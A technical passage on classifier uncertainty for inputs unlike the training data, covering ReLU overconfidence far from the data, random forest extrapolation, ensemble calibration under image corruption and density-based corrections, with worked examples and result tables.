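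## Uncertainty on inputs unlike the training data

Most of the tests so far used cases from the same source as the training data. Good calibration on such a test is weak evidence of good calibration on other inputs, because calibration is measured as an average over the test cases. Suppose a test set has 10,000 scans, 50 of them from a new type of scanner. If the classifier's average confidence on those 50 is 95% but only 55% of its labels are right, they add at most 0.002 to the ECE. At a hospital that uses only the new scanner, the ECE would be at least 0.40.

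*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes unfamiliar inputs that have a right label from those that have none, and a classifier should treat the two differently. A blurred photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so the classifier's confidence can still match its accuracy, and it should fall as blur causes more mistakes. A photograph of a bicycle has no right label if the classes are cat, chicken and dog, so the most one can ask is that the confidence is low and the entropy high.

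### Networks far from the data

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that such networks become almost certain of some class if the input moves far enough in almost any direction.

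For any given input, some units are on and the rest are off. As long as that pattern stays the same, each raw score is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. Each pattern covers a flat-sided region of the input space. There are finitely many regions, and a straight line that leaves one can never re-enter it. If we multiply an input *x* by an ever larger number α, the result must therefore end up in one region and stay there. From then on, the gap between the scores of classes *k* and *j* is

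$$z_k(\alpha x) - z_j(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_j)\cdot x + (a_k - a_j)$$

where *v* holds a class's weights in that region and *a* is its constant. The class whose score rises fastest pulls ahead of the others without limit, so its softmax probability approaches 1.

Suppose a two-class network has a score gap of 0.5, which gives a confidence of 62% and an entropy of 0.96 bits. At ten times the distance, ignoring the constants, the gap is 5, the confidence is 99.3% and the entropy is 0.06 bits. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 2 only doubles the distance needed to reach the same confidence.

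Averaging several such networks doesn't guarantee high uncertainty far from the training data either. Each member gives some class a probability close to 1 there, so the averaged probability of each class is close to the fraction of members that predict it. If all ten members predict the same class, predictive entropy and mutual information are both close to zero. If seven predict one class and three predict another, both are close to 0.88 bits.

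The theorem applies only to networks whose scores are piecewise linear, which include most ResNets but not Vision Transformers. It also requires that no two classes have identical weights in the final region, a condition Hein and colleagues consider very weak. The theorem describes confidence only in the limit, so confidence may fall before it rises.

The inputs must also be able to grow without limit. A blood test result in the wrong units can be a thousand times too large, but a pixel can't be brighter than white. To see whether the problem still affects images, Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by an increasing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. After they moved the pixel values back into the valid range, each of the four networks they tested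 was still more than 95% confident on over 98% of the images.

Not every classifier behaves this way. A radial basis function network builds its scores from bumps centred on the training points, each with height $e^{-\gamma d^2}$ at distance *d*. Far from all the points, every score is close to zero, so the *K* classes get nearly equal probabilities. Hein and colleagues prove that each probability is within ε of 1/*K* if the nearest training point is at a distance *r* with

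$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{A}{\ln(1 + K\varepsilon)}$$

where *A* is the largest total difference between two classes' weights on the bumps. With two classes, γ = 1 and *A* = 10, both probabilities are between 0.49 and 0.51 from a distance of about 2.5.

One proposed remedy for ReLU networks is to make half the images in each training batch noise and penalise high confidence on them in the loss. A stronger version, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), first alters each noise image slightly to make the network as confident as possible, then penalises the confidence on the altered image. The table shows the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10.

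| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with noise | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

The methods did not noticeably reduce the network's accuracy, but they also did not lower its confidence on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those in CIFAR-10 but show other classes. After ACET, the network still reached 99.9% confidence on noise images when they were multiplied by a large enough factor, with a median of 45. Hein and colleagues conclude that only a change of architecture can remove the problem completely.

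### Forests beyond their last split

A random forest's confidence stops changing as an input moves far from the training data. Each tree has a last threshold on every feature, and an input beyond it lands in the same leaf however far out it is. The forest's confidence can therefore stay high on inputs very different from those it was trained on.

Suppose a large forest predicts whether a lump is malignant from its diameter alone. The lumps in the training data measure 4 to 40 mm, and someone enters 400 mm by mistake. Every threshold lies below 40 mm, so the forest gives this entry the same probability as the largest training lump. The table shows what that probability could be if all the other lumps above 25 mm are malignant.

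| Largest training lump | Outermost leaf of each tree | Probability of malignancy from 40 mm up | Predictive entropy (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malignant | Pure | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Benign | Pure | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Benign | 20 cases | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.04 |

In the first row, the forest classifies an impossible lump with certainty. In the second, the lump lands in a benign leaf in about 63% of the trees, those whose resamples include the benign patient, and in a malignant leaf in the rest. This disagreement comes from one patient, and the mutual information is as high at 40 mm as at 400 mm, so it doesn't show that 400 mm is unfamiliar. With 20 cases in each outermost leaf, that patient has little influence and the disagreement nearly disappears.

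Counting the cases in a leaf doesn't help detect inputs unlike the training data, because the outermost leaf holds the same 20 cases whether the new lump measures 40 mm or 400 mm. Shaker and Hüllermeier's plausibility measure relies on those counts, so it doesn't change with distance either. With more features, an unusual combination of values can make the trees disagree. But if an input is unusual only in a feature the trees never use, that has no effect on the forest's uncertainty.

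### Six methods on data with known probabilities

Grefsrud and colleagues tested six methods on two artificial datasets, each with two features and two classes. The chance of each class depended only on the distance from the origin. Most points lay within about 30 units of the origin in one dataset and 20 in the other. The team trained the methods on 250 to 10,000 points, then tested them on 10,000 ordinary points, on a "near" set 80 to 120 units from the origin and on a "far" set 700 to 1,000 units from it.

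Four of the methods used ReLU networks:

- an ordinary ensemble
- an ensemble with a "conflictual" loss, designed to make uncertainty fall as the data grow
- dropout sampling
- evidential deep learning, in which a single network predicts a whole distribution over the class probabilities

The other two were a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture model. A Gaussian process assumes that nearby inputs have similar scores, so the training data provide little information about a distant input's score. A mixture model uses a combination of clusters to describe where the points of each class lie. The study measured uncertainty by the standard deviation of the estimated class probability, not by entropy.

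All six methods were reasonably well calibrated where there were many training points. On the near and far sets, the networks generally gave probabilities close to 1 with a standard deviation close to 0, which implies almost no entropy. Evidential deep learning was noisier on one dataset, where its probabilities averaged about 0.9. The members of the ordinary ensemble clearly disagreed only when trained on 5,000 points from that dataset.

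The Gaussian process gave probabilities near 0.5 and high uncertainty on both sets, as it should. The mixture model was also uncertain on both, but its probabilities drifted from 0.5 towards 1 as the training set grew. Grefsrud and colleagues suspect numerical error, because the model has to compare extremely small densities so far from the training data.

The networks' probabilities weren't wrong. One class spreads further from the origin than the other, and the formulas that generated the data make that class almost certain 80 units out. The networks extrapolated a trend from the edge of the data, and the trend happened to hold. The Gaussian process's 0.5 was further from the truth, but it reflected the lack of training data there.

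A third dataset, in which the two classes had identical distributions, removed this advantage. The true probability was 0.5 everywhere, but far from the data, the estimates from the two ensembles and dropout sampling varied greatly with the direction and the training settings. Evidential deep learning could give 0.5, but with a standard deviation near zero. The Gaussian process stayed near 0.5, but its uncertainty shrank nearly to zero everywhere as data were added. Only the mixture model gave both 0.5 and high uncertainty far from the data. Neither it nor the Gaussian process could handle more than 2,000 training points in this test.

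Even with perfect probabilities, predictive entropy couldn't have distinguished the unfamiliar points in this third dataset, because it would have been 1 bit at every point, near the training data or far from it.

Changing the settings of the ReLU networks didn't solve the problem, because the settings that gave less extreme probabilities far from the training data also made the networks worse on ordinary points. Replacing the ReLUs with tanh units, whose output is bounded, sometimes made uncertainty rise with distance without reducing accuracy. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising beyond their three datasets. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà also concluded in *Trust Issues* (2020) that uncertainty estimates don't reliably detect unfamiliar inputs in tabular medical data.

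### Ensembles on damaged images

Less extreme shifts are more common in practice, and much of the reputation of deep ensembles comes from a test on such shifts. Ovadia and colleagues damaged CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs in 16 ways at five levels of severity. They also tested networks that predict ad clicks, after replacing some of the categories in the data with random ones. The table gives the median and upper quartile of the ECE over the altered versions of each test set.

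| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Adverts, median | Adverts, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.085 | 0.116 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

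On the photographs, a temperature fitted to undamaged images improved calibration, but the ensemble was much better calibrated under severe damage. Networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated than the originals under moderate or severe damage, so the ensemble's advantage probably didn't come from its size. An ensemble of five networks was enough to get most of the benefit.

The advertising results were less favourable. Temperature scaling made the network's calibration worse, and the ensemble's ECE was no better than a single network's. The ensemble still had the best median Brier score, at 0.366 compared with 0.385 for a single network.

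Inputs from new classes were even harder. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on DNA from ten groups of bacteria, then tested them on a mix of DNA from those groups and 60 others. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of their predictions with at least 90% confidence were right.

Later results suggest that the ensemble's advantage is less general. Averaging helps overconfident networks by lowering their confidence, but the newer networks in Hekler and colleagues' study were already underconfident on ImageNet. In Sadanandan and Behzadan's study, the ensemble was worse than a single model at ranking errors on chest X-rays from a new hospital.

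### Replacing regions with densities

ReLU networks and random forests both divide the input space into regions, and the outermost ones extend forever. *Simple Calibration via Geodesic Kernels* (Dey, Xu and colleagues, 2022) keeps the regions that contain training cases but replaces the prediction inside each one with a Gaussian bump. Each bump is centred on the average of the region's training cases, and its width reflects how spread out they are.

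For a new input, the method first finds the nearest region. In a forest, the distance between two inputs is the share of trees in which they land in different leaves, so two inputs that share a leaf in 70 of 100 trees are 0.3 apart. In a network, the method compares which units are on along each path through the layers. It then calculates a density for each class *k*:

$$f_k(x) = \frac{n_{rk}}{n_k}\,G_r(x) + \frac{b}{\log n}$$

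Here $G_r$ is the nearest region's bump, $n_{rk}$ is the number of training cases of class *k* in that region, $n_k$ is the number in the whole training set, *n* is the total number of cases and *b* is a small constant. A refinement also uses cases from similar regions. The probabilities are the densities multiplied by each class's overall frequency and rescaled to sum to 1.

Suppose two classes are equally common, the first term is 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other at the centre of the bump, and the constant is 0.01. The more likely class gets a probability of 0.89 at the centre, 0.64 three standard deviations away and 0.50 five away. The entropy rises from 0.49 bits to 0.94 and then 1.00. Far from the data, only the constant remains, so the prediction returns to the class frequencies.

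Dey and colleagues tested the density versions on 45 tabular datasets, with artificial inputs up to five times as far from the origin as the furthest training case. On these inputs, the density versions' confidence was much closer to the largest class frequency than that of the original forests and networks, and their accuracy on ordinary cases was similar or better. Isotonic regression and Platt scaling failed completely on the distant inputs. For a forest, this is because these corrections use only its predicted probability, which is the same far away as at the edge of the data.

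They also tested a Vision Transformer trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows its average confidence on unfamiliar images, calculated from their error measure. The ideal confidence by that measure is 0.10, the frequency of each class.

| Method | CIFAR-100 | House numbers | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| ACET | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
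| Outlier exposure | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Density version | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

Outlier exposure trains the network to have low confidence on a separate collection of images. ACET worked on noise again, but it did not work on house numbers, although it had done well on them in Hein and colleagues' test. Dey and colleagues attribute such inconsistencies to differences in architecture and in the images used for training and testing. The density version reduced accuracy from 98.1% to 97.5%.

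The density version has an advantage on this measure because it is designed to return to the class frequencies. When the task was only to tell CIFAR-100 photographs from CIFAR-10 ones by confidence, isotonic regression did about as well, with an AUROC of 0.96 against 0.95. Its confidence on the unfamiliar photographs was much too high, but still usually lower than on familiar ones.

A rule based on entropy can also miss an unfamiliar case if the classifier uses the class frequencies as its probabilities. If 1% of women screened have cancer, a scan unlike any in the training data would get a 1% probability of cancer and an entropy of only 0.08 bits. A rule that refers scans with high entropy would pass it as clear. The hospital would need a separate measure of how far the scan is from the training data, such as the height of the nearest bump.
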